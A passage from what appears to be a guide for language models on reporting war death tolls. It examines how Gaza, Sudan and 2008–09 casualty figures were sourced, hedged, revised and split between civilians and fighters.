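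OCHA invited the misreading by not explaining the change. *UN Halves Its Estimate of Women and Children Killed in Gaza* (2024), from FDD, an American think tank critical of Hamas, points out that the new figures exactly matched a ministry report of 2 May, but that OCHA had given no source for them. The State of Israel complained on X that OCHA had made the change without any statement, "almost as if this reduction was a secret", according to HuffPost UK's *UN Corrects Israeli Claim It Made Significant Changes To Official Death Count*. OCHA did not add a note on where the old and new breakdowns came from until its 15 May edition. It had reported Israeli deaths more clearly. Its 3 May and 8 May editions both list over 1,200 deaths from the 7 October attack and its aftermath, and separately 1,162 identified deaths, so readers had no reason to think that the second number replaced the first.

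Comparing shares is fairer. Women and children made up about 69 per cent of all reported deaths in the old breakdown and 52 per cent of identified deaths in the new one. If the 52 per cent share applied to all 34,622 deaths, about 17,900 of the dead would be women and children, which is a quarter fewer than the earlier 24,000 rather than half.

Even so, the critics had a point about the old numbers. The ministry had identified 12,756 women and children and had another 9,936 deaths still to identify. Had every one of those been a woman or child, the total would have been:

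12,756 + 9,936 = 22,692

That is still below 24,000, so the media office's breakdown was almost certainly wrong. The new breakdown lists older people separately, and the media office may have counted older women as women, but this would close the gap only if about two-thirds of the older people were women and the unidentified dead included no men.

The UN maintained in *Gaza death toll, OHCHR* (2024) that neither the toll nor the proportion of women and children had gone down. It was right about the toll, but UN officials didn't need to defend the proportion as well. A WHO spokesman, Christian Lindmeier, put women and children at about 60 per cent of the dead, but the ministry's figures give 60 per cent only if older people of both sexes are included. Lindmeier also said that revisions are normal in wartime, and that Israel had lowered its own toll for the 7 October attack to 1,200, according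 to The National (2024).

Haq told JNS, a Jewish news agency, that the new numbers were "verified" and the old ones were not. He had also told reporters that the UN could not independently verify the ministry's figures, so the ministry must have done the verifying itself. Words such as "verified" and "confirmed" need attribution as much as numbers do.

The old breakdown also survived elsewhere in the UN. On 15 May, UNICEF's *State of Palestine Humanitarian Situation Report No. 25* (2024) still gave 14,100 children and 9,200 women, crediting the health ministry. A chatbot searching for UN figures from that month could find two numbers of dead children, one nearly twice the other, both published by UN agencies and credited to the same ministry. It could report the change like this:

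In May 2024, OCHA stopped using the Gaza media office's breakdown of all reported deaths and began using the health ministry's breakdown of the 24,686 dead it had identified. The ministry's overall total, about 35,000, did not fall.

### What Israel's military said in January 2026

On 29 January 2026, a senior Israeli military official briefed reporters on condition of anonymity. Fabian's *IDF believes 70,000 Gazans killed in war, as claimed by Hamas* reports that, according to the official, the army thought the Gaza health ministry's count was largely accurate and the toll was around 70,000. News outlets differed on the figure and its source. JTA's *IDF official says 71,000 killed in Gaza war* puts the toll at 71,000. According to ABC57's *Israeli military reportedly acknowledges 70,000 killed in Gaza after previously casting doubt*, Israel's public broadcaster Kan attributed the information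 to COGAT, the military agency that coordinates aid to Gaza. Haaretz's headline, *IDF Accepts Gaza Health Ministry Death Toll of Over 71,000 Palestinians Killed* (2026), names the army rather than the official.

Reuters attributed the information carefully. In *Israel military reported to accept death toll of around 70,000 in Gaza*, Ayyub (2026) credits Israeli media, which were citing senior military officials. Other outlets were less careful. In *Israel broadly accepts Gaza ministry death toll*, written for the German broadcaster DW, Camino Gonzalez (2026) attributes one quotation to "a government official". The Washington Examiner's headline, *Israel accepts Gaza Health Ministry’s estimate of 70,000 Palestinians killed during war*, attributes the acceptance to Israel as a whole.

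By the evening of the briefing, the army had told JTA that the published details did "not reflect official IDF data". A military spokesman, Nadav Shoshani, said the same on X the next day, and The New Arab reported this as Israel denying that it had accepted the toll. But Shoshani's statement did not deny that the briefing had taken place or that about 70,000 people had died, and it offered no other number. When CNN asked whether the army had any data on Palestinian deaths, a spokesperson did not answer. Both "Israel accepts" and "Israel denies" therefore go too far. An accurate sentence would be:

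In January 2026, Israeli news outlets reported that unnamed senior military officials estimated the war had killed about 70,000 people in Gaza. The army said the published details did not reflect its official data, but it gave no figure of its own.

The briefing is still evidence. Israel had long accused the ministry of inflating its figures, so Israeli officers had little to gain from agreeing with them. But officials who speak anonymously risk less by making an admission, and their superiors can disown it. Named Israelis have also given figures close to the ministry's. In September 2025 Herzi Halevi, who had commanded the army until earlier that year, said that more than 200,000 people in Gaza had been killed or injured. In May 2024 Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu put deaths at 14,000 combatants and about 16,000 civilians, a total about 14 per cent below the ministry's, though he offered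 no documentation.

None of them explained where their numbers came from. If the army counted the dead using its own intelligence, it is a second producer, and its agreement with the ministry is strong confirmation. If its analysts read the ministry's lists and found them believable, the army is an endorser. The second seems more likely, since Fabian notes that Israel never countered the ministry's count with an exact count of its own. The official also said that the army did not yet know how many of the 70,000 had died directly from the fighting. A model should not cite the briefing as an independent count.

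### The label "Hamas-run"

The BBC tells its journalists to say that the ministry "is Hamas-run — as is the rest of the government of Gaza", according to Jewish News' *BBC issues new reporting guidelines to staff covering the Israel-Palestine conflict*. This fits older BBC guidance in *Section 11 War*, which says naming sources is particularly important in wartime when claims conflict, and warns that first casualty estimates often prove inaccurate. But the BBC style guide *Israel and the Palestinians* also tells journalists to avoid terms that one side favours, and people who want readers to distrust the ministry tend to favour "Hamas-run".

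Other news organisations sometimes omit the label. In the Associated Press report *Palestinian death toll in Gaza tops 73,000, officials say, as Israel strikes*, Shurafa and Magdy (2026) write just "Gaza's Health Ministry". NPR's *Over 1,000 people killed during Gaza ceasefire, Palestinian authorities say* (2026) describes the ministry as staffed by medical professionals, with detailed records that are "viewed as generally reliable". This is useful, but NPR leaves out that the ministry is part of the Hamas government, which a reader would also want to know.

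The case for the label is that Hamas is fighting the war and many readers don't know who runs the ministry. The Gaza Humanitarian Foundation, which distributed food in Gaza, made a harsher version of this case in July 2025 while disputing press coverage of 20 deaths. It called the ministry "the propaganda arm of a terrorist organization" (GHFUpdates, 2025). The foundation had a stake in how the press reported those deaths.

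Critics of the label "Hamas-run health ministry" reply that it gives readers a reason to doubt the figures without the reasons to trust them. The BBC defends it as transparency. *Media Analysis*, a campaign document that includes a template for complaints to the BBC, counted 144 BBC articles with the label and found that only two mentioned the UN's support for the figures. The count is a campaigner's, but leaving out that support is a real fault wherever it happens. Pro-Israel critics also object to the label, and the Algemeiner's *How the Media Completely Ignores Hamas’ Role and Actions in Gaza* complains that it makes the ministry sound separate from Hamas.

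The label "Hamas-run" is accurate, but a reader who knows only that about two sources can't tell whose figures to believe. In May 2024, the label applied to both the media office and the health ministry. The media office's breakdown was almost certainly wrong, while the ministry's later breakdown by age and sex closely matched the household survey.

No published experiment seems to have tested how the label "Hamas-run" affects what readers believe. *State media tagging does not affect perceived tweet accuracy* provides the closest evidence, from an experiment in May 2022 in which 2,555 Americans read tweets from state media outlets, some with Twitter's "state-affiliated media" tag. They rated the accuracy of false tweets on a scale from 1 to 4, giving them 1.92 without the tag and 1.96 with it, a difference that chance could easily explain. The tag did not measurably affect belief in true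 tweets either. A fact-check label on the false tweets lowered their rating to 1.73.

Most participants had not noticed the small grey tag. Between 15 and 31 per cent correctly recalled it, compared with 52 per cent for the fact-check label. In earlier experiments, more prominent tags did reduce belief in false content. "Hamas-run" appears in the sentence itself, and many readers have strong feelings about Hamas, so it could well have more effect than the tag. If it does, it might lower belief in accurate figures as well as inaccurate ones. A sentence about how accurate the ministry's figures have proved would give readers a better basis for deciding whether to believe them.

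News organisations routinely attribute figures to other warring governments. Reuters credits the 7 October death toll to "Israeli tallies", and OCHA credited it to Israeli media citing official sources. Both phrases name Israel, so readers can see the source's interest without an extra label. The same is true of "Russia's defence ministry". "Gaza's health ministry" doesn't name Hamas, so there is a reason to mention Hamas once. But journalists don't usually write "the Putin-run defence ministry", and repeating "Hamas-run" at every figure treats one government's ministry differently from the others.

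*Media Coverage of War Victims* found that, in the first year of the Gaza war, the BBC, CNN and the *New York Times* disproportionately used doubtful language for Palestinian victim numbers compared with Israeli ones. Al Jazeera English did so much less or not at all. Some of the gap may have been justified, since most of the Israeli dead had been identified, while the Palestinian count was incomplete and still rising. The study does not compare Gaza's ministry with those of Russia, Ukraine or other governments at war.

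A model can apply one rule to all of them. It should identify the warring party behind a figure once if the source's name doesn't already do so, and then say what is known about that source's accuracy. For Russia, that could be:

> Russia's defence ministry said in September 2022 that 5,937 of its soldiers had died. Russian death records later showed that this was far too low.

### When naming the first source is not enough

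Attribution can make a well-supported figure look weaker than it is. "Ukraine says that hundreds of thousands of Russian soldiers have died" is true, but a reader may take it for wartime propaganda. Russia's own leaked death records show at least 490,000 deaths, so a model should cite those records instead of the Ukrainian government.

For Gaza, the household survey provides separate evidence of the overall number of violent deaths. Even its most cautious range starts at 54,100 by early January 2025, so a model can state without attribution that more than 50,000 people in Gaza had died violently by then. The survey didn't measure the toll at al-Ahli hospital, so a model should still attribute the figure of 471 deaths there to the ministry.

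The survey supports only part of the current total, which WAFA put at 74,812. "The Hamas-run health ministry claims that 74,812 people have died" leaves out all the checks, while "74,812 people have died" hides both the source and the undercount. A better answer would be:

> Gaza's health ministry, part of the Hamas government, had recorded 74,812 deaths by 5 December 2026. An independent household survey found that the ministry had missed many violent deaths in the war's first 15 months.

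## Hedging: matching the wording to the uncertainty

A hedge should show how wrong a figure could be, which naming the source doesn't do. In the strict sense, a model's hedges are well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right. For example, about nine in ten of the ranges it calls 90 per cent likely to contain the true death toll should contain it. Nobody can check this for most wars, because the true toll is never known. But a model can at least indicate roughly how far off a figure may be, and in which direction.

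"Figures are disputed and cannot be verified" does neither. It is a blanket hedge, which a model could attach to any war. It makes a nearly complete list of names sound doubtful and a guess sound respectable, and a reader who sees it after every death toll learns nothing about the one in front of them. Compare this:

> A household survey put violent deaths in Gaza at about 75,000 by early January 2025. The true number could plausibly be 10,000 lower or 20,000 higher.

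### What a confidence interval leaves out

The Gaza survey's 95 per cent interval, 63,600 to 86,800, covers only sampling error, the uncertainty that comes from interviewing a sample of households instead of all of them. More interviews would have narrowed the interval.

Systematic error pushes every sample in the same direction, so more interviews don't reduce it. If all the missing people whom the survey counted as alive had been killed, which the researchers consider implausible, the toll would be about 87,400, just above the top of the interval. Deaths in the areas that interviewers couldn't enter probably matter more and could raise the estimate to about 95,500. Spagat and colleagues warn that their intervals "do not capture systematic biases" and are only "indicative ranges".

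Disagreement between sources is a separate problem, and the range of their figures is not a confidence interval. One bad study can widen it, as happened with Iraq, and sources that copy one another can make it far too narrow. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program publishes a low, a best and a high figure for each event. These mostly record which numbers the available reports gave, and Vesco and colleagues point out that they aren't a margin of error, though they look like one. In about half of the records, the low figure is the same as the best one.

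### A point, a range or a minimum

A model can give a single figure when a list of the dead is close to complete. The Kosovo Memory Book, which the Humanitarian Law Center in Belgrade compiled after the war of 1998–99, lists 13,517 deaths, and researchers think it includes nearly all of them. A model can therefore say that about 13,500 people died, without further hedging.

A model should give a range when researchers have estimated the unrecorded deaths and can say how far off their estimate might be, as in the Gaza survey. If it quotes "64,000 to 87,000", it should add that the range accounts only for sampling error, since most people will assume the true toll must fall within it.

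A model should report recorded deaths as a minimum when nobody can estimate how many others there were. In October 2025 the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), the paramilitary group fighting Sudan's army, captured the city of El Fasher. According to CSIS's *The Sudan War in 10 Charts*, the RSF and allied militias killed more than 6,000 people in the first three days, "but the total death toll is significantly higher". The quoted clause is a good hedge because it makes clear whether the count is too high or too low.

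"At least" is wrong in front of a central estimate. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) reported that the Gaza survey found "at least 75,200 people have died violently", but 75,200 is the survey's central estimate. Going by sampling error alone, the true number is about as likely to be below it as above it. The survey's minimum would be 63,600, or 54,100 on its most cautious analysis. One of the survey's authors works at PRIO, so even an organisation with expert knowledge can make this mistake.

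"Up to" causes the opposite problem, because readers who see only the top of a range will remember that number. Tom Perriello, then the US special envoy for Sudan, told Congress that between 15,000 and 150,000 people had died there, according to Globeistan's *Sudan’s civil war has left at least 62,000 dead by our estimate*. ACLED, a group that tracks political violence worldwide, mentions only that Perriello cited estimates of "up to 150,000", though he may have put it that way on another occasion.

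### Sudan, where no total is good enough

Sudan registered deaths poorly even before the war began in April 2023. Since then, blackouts and fighting have kept out most of the people who might have counted the dead. The most careful study covers only one state and 14 months.

*War-time mortality in Sudan* (Dahab, AbuKoura and colleagues, 2025) uses three lists of the dead, compiled from a public online survey, a second survey that people passed along their private networks, and about 150 social media pages with obituaries. For Khartoum State, the lists held roughly 2,700 different people. Capture-recapture gave an estimate of 61,202 deaths from all causes (interval 22,286 to 209,151), of which 26,024 were violent (12,571 to 58,704).

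About 95 per cent of the estimated deaths were on none of the lists. The total therefore depends heavily on how many names the lists share, which was hard to establish because many records were incomplete and a few names, such as Mohamed and Ahmed, are very common. The researchers scored each possible match from 1 to 5. The estimated total ranged from 21,000 to 211,000, depending on the scores they required to treat two records as the same person. With the more plausible settings, the total was fairly stable, but the estimate of violent deaths still ranged from about 7,000 to 26,000, and the published figure is at the top of that range.

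The interval is so wide partly because the researchers included the uncertainty about matching in it. It does not account for other errors. For example, children made up no more than 5 per cent of the names on any list, which the researchers call implausibly low. Paul Spiegel of Johns Hopkins University, who was not involved in the study, told Daily Sabah that it is "difficult to know how the various biases" affect the overall numbers, though he called the study important.

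The 61,202 also includes people who would have died without the war, so it is not the war's death toll. It implies 9.7 deaths per 1,000 people a year, compared with a UN figure of 6.5 for the whole of Sudan before the war. At 6.5, about 41,000 people would have died in Khartoum State in peacetime, leaving an excess of about 20,000. That is slightly inconsistent with the estimate of violent deaths, which is higher than 20,000 on its own. Khartoum's pre-war rate was probably below the national average, which would raise the excess and narrow the gap. But the interval for the wartime rate starts at 3.5, so the all-cause estimate alone isn't enough to show that deaths rose.

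Figures for the whole country are even harder to reconcile. allAfrica's *Sudan's Death Toll in 2025 Could Be As High As 100,000* (2026), by Paola Vesco and four co-authors, compares several for 2025. New Vision's *Drones behind nearly 75% of civilian deaths this year in Sudan war* (2026), an AFP report, gives a much higher total for the whole war, while allAfrica's *2,230 Civilian Deaths in Sudan in 10 Months, Most From Drone Strikes* (2026) reports a far lower UN count.

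| Figure | Producer | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,178 | ACLED | April 2023 – June 2024 | Violent deaths tied to incidents |
| 15,000–150,000 | US special envoy | To 2024 | Violent and indirect deaths |
| About 19,000 | ACLED | 2025 | Violent deaths tied to incidents |
| More than 70,000 | Uppsala | 2025 | Direct deaths |
| Up to 100,000 | Vesco and co-authors | 2025 | Direct deaths, allowing for under-reporting |
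| At least 2,230 | UN human rights office | January – October 2026 | Verified civilian deaths |
| More than 200,000 | Not named by AFP | April 2023 – November 2026 | Not stated |

The gap of about 51,000 deaths between ACLED's and Uppsala's counts for 2025 comes largely from one city, El Fasher. Yale University's Humanitarian Research Lab used survivors' reports and satellite images to estimate that at least 60,000 people were killed during and after the city's capture. Uppsala accepts a total like this for a place and period, while ACLED generally wants each death tied to a particular incident and takes the lowest figure when sources disagree.

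A language model should describe ACLED's figures as a "conservative minimum count", which is ACLED's own phrase. ACLED also says its figures are lower than others mainly because the others include indirect deaths. That can't explain the difference from Uppsala, whose 70,000 are all direct deaths, or why the estimate of violent deaths in Khartoum State alone exceeds ACLED's count for the entire country over the same months.

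AFP's figure of more than 200,000 may be right, and it isn't far-fetched if 70,000 people died violently in a single year. But the report doesn't say who made the estimate or whether it includes deaths from hunger and disease, so a model can't judge it.

Researchers have refused to give a total in such a case before. Alhaffar, Basaleem and colleagues (2022), in *Adult mortality before and during the first wave of COVID-19 pandemic*, collected the names of 2,445 dead in nine communities in Yemen but called the confidence intervals around their own death rates "uninformatively large". They still reported what the data could support, which was that death rates seemed higher than before the crisis and that reported deaths peaked between May and July 2020.

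A model can do the same for Sudan. ACLED's two counts in the table don't overlap in time, so together they give a floor of about 39,000 violent deaths, even without the second half of 2024 or any of 2026. An answer could be:

> Nobody has a reliable death toll for Sudan's war. Monitors have recorded at least 39,000 violent deaths, but the true number is probably much higher. Researchers at Uppsala University put it above 70,000 for 2025 alone. Deaths from hunger and disease are mostly uncounted.

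### From a reported toll to a range of likely ones

Dataset users usually get one number per event, with no indication of how far to trust it. Vesco and colleagues tried to fix this by surveying 13 coders on Uppsala's staff in 2023. For an event with 13 reported deaths, for example, each coder judged how likely it was that the true number was exactly 13, between 14 and 24, or in other ranges. In one sample answer, the coder chose 64 per cent for exactly 13, 19 per cent for 14 to 24, and 12 per cent for 4 to 12.

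The coders know recording conventions that outsiders don't. For instance, they enter 3 when a news report says that "many" people died, and 24 when it says "dozens". The researchers fitted a curve to the answers, with a spike at the reported number and a long tail above it. The curve gives a probability distribution for the true toll behind any reported one. To estimate the total for a war, a computer draws a number from each event's distribution, adds the numbers up and repeats this 1,000 times.

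One estimate put the likely toll for Syria in 2020–22 almost 60 per cent above the reported one. For Ethiopia in the same years, the likely toll was close to the reported one, but there was about a 10 per cent chance that the reported toll was at least 10,000 deaths too low and about the same chance that it was at least 10,000 too high. A model should therefore say that the reported figure for Syria is probably well below the true toll, and that the figure for Ethiopia could be wrong by thousands in either direction.

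The distributions are only as good as the coders' judgment, which nobody has tested against a complete list of deaths, and they leave out events that no one reported. Because the computer draws each event's number separately, overestimates and underestimates tend to cancel out. If the coders misjudge hundreds of small events in the same direction, the total will be less certain than it looks. The distributions are still a better guide than Uppsala's own low and high figures, and Vesco and colleagues have released software with the peer-reviewed version that applies the method to new data.

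Gómez-Ugarte and colleagues calculated life expectancy in Gaza thousands of times. Each time, they drew from a range of values for the share of deaths that the ministry had recorded, and also drew the ages and sexes of the dead. The spread of the results gave the interval. Their estimate for 2024 was 40.4 years, with an interval from 37.5 to 43.0, compared with 75 years in 2012–19.

The researchers then tried a range that assumed less undercounting, and estimated life expectancy rose by about ten years, far outside the first interval. Such an interval reflects the uncertainty within the range the researchers chose, but not the possibility that the range itself is wrong. A model quoting the interval should state the assumption behind it, which here is that the ministry missed roughly four deaths in ten.

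### What people hear in "likely"

Chatbots and people don't always mean the same thing by hedging words such as "maybe" and "probably". *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* (Kejriwal, 2026) describes a study in *NPJ Complexity* that compared the percentages models and people attach to these words. The two mostly agreed on extremes like "impossible" but not on the words in between. A model might use "likely" for an 80 per cent chance when a reader takes it to mean about 65 per cent.

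Suppose a model says that violent deaths in Gaza had "likely" passed 70,000 by early January 2025. Based on the survey, the probability of this would be about 80 per cent if sampling error were the only source of uncertainty. A reader who takes "likely" to mean 65 per cent will underestimate the strength of the evidence, and one who takes it to mean "almost certainly" will overestimate it.

The models' percentages also often shifted when the researchers switched from English to Chinese. This is a particular worry for disputed wars, because people on opposing sides often ask in different languages and could receive the same finding with different degrees of doubt.

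The obvious way to make uncertainty clear is to use numbers, as in "about 75,000, with a range from 64,000 to 87,000", but the numbers should come from a study. If a model makes up its own "80 per cent chance", the figure is clear but the reader has no reason to believe it. When nobody has calculated a probability, it's better to give the reason for doubt, for example that investigators couldn't enter the city.

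### Two percentages for the same gap

The Gaza ministry's figure for the survey period was 49,090 and the survey's estimate was 75,200, a difference of 26,110. As a share of the estimate, that is:

26,110 / 75,200 = 34.7%

As a share of the ministry's figure, it is:

26,110 / 49,090 = 53.2%

Someone who reads that the ministry "undercounted by 35 per cent" and adds 35 per cent to its figure gets about 66,000, which is 9,000 deaths too few. If a count misses a share s of all deaths, the true number exceeds the count by a fraction s / (1 − s) of the count. The two percentages are close when s is small, but a count that misses half of all deaths has to rise by 100 per cent.

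Journalists make this mistake, as The New Arab did when it turned a 41 per cent shortfall into a toll 40 per cent above the official one. Gómez-Ugarte and colleagues also slip when they give the limits of their alternative range as "76% underreporting and 124% overreporting". They evidently meant that the ministry's count was between 76 and 124 per cent of the true number, so the largest undercount was 24 per cent. If the ministry had missed 76 per cent of deaths, the true toll would be more than four times its count and life expectancy would have fallen further. Instead it rose, and the researchers explain that the new range assumes less undercounting.

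Even correct percentages can mislead when papers use different bases. Vesco and colleagues write that the smallest events suffer from "around 100%" under-reporting, meaning that the true number is about twice the reported one. The Gaza studies use the estimated total as the base, so the same gap would be 50 per cent, and 100 per cent would mean that no deaths had been reported. A model can avoid the problem by giving the reported and estimated numbers instead of a percentage.

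### Readers who skip the caveat

Some people would prefer a model to withhold uncertain numbers because they think readers remember the number and forget the warning. Their concern is reasonable, since ACLED's page on Sudan gives the Khartoum estimate as 61,000 deaths and omits the interval, whose upper bound is nine times its lower bound. If specialists drop the interval, a student copying a chatbot's answer into an essay probably will too.

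Admitting uncertainty seems to reduce trust in a figure less than many people fear. In experiments that the psychologist Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues published in 2020, giving people a numerical range lowered their trust in the figure and its source only slightly, though verbal statements of uncertainty lowered it more. The experiments used subjects such as unemployment and migration. Readers who already favour one side in a war may react differently, for instance by picking whichever end of the range they like.

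Both concerns favour stating the uncertainty as part of the number. "Between 64,000 and 87,000" is hard to copy without the uncertainty, whereas a warning two sentences after "75,200" is easy to lose. Rounding "61,202" to "very roughly 60,000" also helps, because the exact figure looks like a count of bodies. Withholding the number would help less than it seems, because someone who gets no figure for Sudan from a chatbot will quickly find AFP's 200,000, which has no range and no named source.

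## Context: civilians, fighters, indirect deaths and dates

Context means the facts a reader needs to avoid misreading a correct number. A reader told that 74,812 people have died in Gaza may conclude that they were all civilians, or that the number includes everyone who died of hunger, even if the source and the uncertainty are stated perfectly.

One test for including a fact in an answer is whether a reader would draw a false conclusion about the number without it. By this test, the answer should say that the total includes fighters, but it can omit the 176,423 injured people WAFA also reports, because leaving them out doesn't change what anyone believes about the deaths. The result depends on the question. Israeli deaths on 7 October 2023 don't affect how anyone reads a toll for Gaza, but if the user asks how many people the whole war has killed, a figure for Gaza alone would be misleading.

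Writers can misuse the test by worrying about only one kind of mistake. A writer who fears that readers will blame Israel too much will mention only the fighters, and one who fears that readers will blame it too little will mention only the bodies under the rubble. Both facts pass the test, so both belong in the answer.

### Why the ministry's list doesn't show who was a fighter

By January 2026, Israeli officers accepted a total of about 70,000 deaths, and the dispute had largely moved to how many of the dead were civilians. Gaza's health ministry doesn't record who was a civilian, because hospital staff can't tell from a body whether someone belonged to an armed group.

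Hamas also has reason to hide its losses. During the 2008–09 war it told users of its main online forum not to post the names or pictures of dead fighters until the fighting ended, according to the Meir Amit Intelligence and Terrorism Information Center's *The number of Hamas operatives killed in Operation Cast Lead*. The centre is not a neutral source, since it wrote Israel's rebuttal of a UN inquiry into that war.

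The household survey estimated that women, children and older people made up 56.2 per cent of the dead. Treating that figure as the civilian share assumes that every dead man aged 18 to 64 was a fighter and that nobody else was. Israeli intelligence lists about 48,000 active members of armed groups in Gaza, where roughly half a million men are of that age, so most men there are not fighters. The 56.2 per cent is therefore closer to a minimum for the civilian share.

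Some teenagers fight, which could lower that minimum slightly. In the survey's sample, Spagat and colleagues recorded the violent deaths of 31 boys and 11 girls aged 12 to 17. But boys also outnumbered girls, by 23 to 16, among children aged 5 to 11, who are too young to fight. Chance could explain this smaller gap, or boys may spend more time outdoors.

### Israel's count of fighters killed

Israeli officials have given many figures for fighters killed, and the running total has sometimes fallen. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, a joint investigation with Local Call and the Guardian, lists more than 10,000 in November 2023 but 7,860 a month later. The army claimed 13,000 in February 2024 but 12,000 the following week, then 17,000 that August but 14,000 in October. The October figure covered only deaths the army considered highly probable,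 so a stricter standard may explain the drop from August.

An Israeli security source told the reporters that the early figures came largely from commanders' reports of how many fighters they had killed. One battalion in Rafah recorded about 100 dead Palestinians as terrorists, although one of its officers testified that all but two had been unarmed.

Military intelligence also kept a database of named fighters. In May 2025 it listed 7,330 as certainly dead and 1,570 as probably dead, about 8,900 in all. The health ministry's total was then 53,000:

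1 − 8,900 / 53,000 = 83%

This calculation treats everyone who isn't in the database as a civilian. The reporters' own sources said that the database omits fighters whom the army couldn't identify, and Gazans who fought without belonging to Hamas or Islamic Jihad. The headline's "at least 83%" is wrong because counting those fighters would lower the civilian share. But the ministry's total was probably too low, and counting the missing civilians would raise the share. The army didn't dispute the figures at first. Three weeks later it called them incorrect, but gave no figures of its own.

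+972 Magazine also cites a Palestinian analyst, Muhammad Shehada, who said officials of Hamas and Islamic Jihad put their losses at about 6,500 in December 2024. This only weakly supports the database, since armed groups tend to understate their own dead.

In January 2026, military sources gave the highest Israeli estimate of fighters killed, about 25,000, according to All Israel News' *Gaza death toll*. An Israeli official said the same week that work to distinguish fighters from others among the dead was still going on, Camino Gonzalez reported. Six months later, the government and the army had still not published comprehensive figures, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF killed over 400 Hamas, Palestinian Islamic Jihad terrorists since October*.

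### Estimating fighters from the number of dead men

Some analysts infer the number of fighters from the surplus of men among the dead. If civilian men died as often as women, the extra men would have to be fighters. In the ministry's breakdown from October 2026, the surplus is:

35,555 men − 11,301 women = 24,254

That is a third of the deaths, which would mean two-thirds of the dead were civilians. Salo Aizenberg, who objected to the ministry's handling of natural deaths, found a similar surplus in its January data, along with about 2,000 more deaths among teenage boys than teenage girls. The two surpluses together nearly match the Israeli estimate of 25,000.

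The match is less impressive than it looks, because civilian men probably die more often than civilian women. Men are more likely to dig in the rubble or go out for food, and soldiers are more likely to mistake them for fighters. In October 2024 Action on Armed Violence, a British charity, estimated how many of 40,717 dead were fighters under different assumptions. Assuming that equal numbers of civilian men and women had died, it got 10,595. Using the ratio of men to women among civilians known to have died in air strikes lowered the estimate to 7,888, and allowing for other kinds of attack lowered it to 6,366.

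Aizenberg also subtracts 10,000 to 12,000 natural deaths from the total, leaving about 60,000. Since the list is missing many violent deaths, subtracting the natural ones without adding those makes the civilian share look too small.

| Fighters killed | Source | Total deaths used | Civilian share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14,000 (May 2024) | Netanyahu | 30,000 (his own figure) | 53% |
| 6,366–10,595 (October 2024) | Action on Armed Violence | 40,717 (ministry) | 74–84% |
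| 20,000 (January 2025) | Herzi Halevi, then head of the army | 75,200 (household survey) | 73% |
| 8,900 (May 2025) | Israeli intelligence database | 53,000 (ministry) | 83% |
| 25,000 (January 2026) | Israeli military sources | 71,667 (ministry) | 65% |
| 25,000 (January 2026) | Aizenberg, using the Israeli estimate | 60,000 (ministry, less natural deaths) | 58% |

Halevi gave his figure before the survey came out, but the two cover almost the same period. Even if all 20,000 were fighters, nearly three-quarters of the people killed by then were civilians. Civilians are the majority in every row, including the one based on Netanyahu's numbers. A model can therefore say without hedging that most of the dead were civilians. "Roughly 60 to 85 per cent" is about as precise as the evidence allows for the civilian share.

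The civilian share has also changed during the war. The Guardian's *Civilians made up 15 of every 16 people killed by Israel* (2025) reports that data from ACLED, the conflict monitor, implied a civilian share of about 15 in 16 between March and September 2025. Israel claimed to have killed nearly twice as many fighters as ACLED counted in those months, which would make the share about seven in eight.

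The civilian share of deaths seems to have been lower since the ceasefire. In July 2026 The Jerusalem Post reported that Israel had killed about 420 fighters out of roughly 1,000 people killed since October 2025, and concluded that fewer than half of those killed by Israel were civilians. That is true only if Hamas killed more than 160 of the 1,000, and the article mentions only "dozens or more". By late September the army's figure was about 500 fighters (Confino 2026, *Israel har dræbt omkring 500 terrorister under våbenhvilen i Gaza*). The ministry had already counted 1,369 deaths two weeks earlier, so even on the army's figure more than 60 per cent of the dead were not fighters.

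### The war of 2008–09

An earlier three-week war in Gaza, which Israel called Operation Cast Lead, shows how such a dispute can depend on definitions. Israel National News' *Fighting in Gaza* gives the Israeli army's breakdown of the dead. WAFA's *773 of the Killed in Operation Cast Lead Did Not Take Part* (2009) gives the breakdown by the Israeli human rights group B'Tselem.

| | Israeli army | B'Tselem, September 2009 |
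|---|---|---|
| All deaths | 1,166 | 1,387 |
| Fighters | 709 | 330 |
| Police | Counted as fighters | 248 |
| Civilians who took no part | 295 | 773 |
| Unclear | 162 | 36 |

B'Tselem later raised its count of fighters killed to 350, about half of Israel's count of 709. Most of the gap comes from the police. If B'Tselem had counted the 248 police officers killed as fighters, its count would have been 598, and the gap would have shrunk from 359 to 111.

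Most of those officers died when Israel bombed police stations on the first day. Israel considered any armed member of Hamas a fighter. Under the laws of war, however, police are presumed to be civilians unless they belong to the armed forces or take a direct part in the fighting. B'Tselem knew that some officers were also in armed groups but couldn't tell how many, so it put the police in a separate category. Civilians make up 74 per cent of its list if the police count as civilians, and 56 per cent if they count as fighters.

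In November 2010 Hamas's interior minister, Fathi Hamad, told the newspaper *Al-Hayat* that 250 members of "Hamas and the various factions" had died at police stations on the first day, along with 200 to 300 fighters from the Qassam Brigades, Hamas's armed wing, and 150 security personnel. Those figures add up to 600 to 700. Israel brought the interview to the UN's attention in the UN Human Rights Council's *Letter dated 9 December 2010 from the Permanent Representative of Israel* (2010).

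Hamad's statement discredits the figure Hamas gave just after the war, when a Qassam Brigades spokesman admitted only 48 dead. It also supports Israel's total if police and security personnel count as fighters, but it doesn't settle whether they should. Hamad's figure of 200 to 300 Qassam fighters fits well with B'Tselem's 350, which includes fighters from other groups. The Meir Amit Intelligence and Terrorism Information Center wrote that most of the 700 belonged to the Qassam Brigades, which contradicts the numbers it had just quoted.

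Hamad also had a motive to make the number large. He was answering the accusation that ordinary people had suffered because of Hamas's war, and he asked whether Hamas was "not a part of the people", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Hamas confirms losses in Cast Lead for first time*. He gave round numbers and no names. In the same interview he falsely claimed that 50 Israelis had died and that Israel was hiding most of the deaths.

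The episode is a reason not to dismiss Israeli figures for fighters out of hand, or to trust Hamas's wartime figures for its own losses. It can't show that 25,000 is right today, because the army hasn't published the names or the definition behind it. A model quoting a figure for fighters should say whether it includes police, if the source makes that clear.

### The projection of 186,000 deaths

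In July 2024 *The Lancet* published a letter by three researchers, Rasha Khatib, Martin McKee and Salim Yusuf, suggesting that the war in Gaza might cause up to 186,000 deaths. Many people cited this as a finding, often as the number already killed. The researchers had not measured any deaths. They took the 37,396 deaths that the ministry had reported and assumed four indirect deaths for each of them:

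37,396 × (1 + 4) = 186,980

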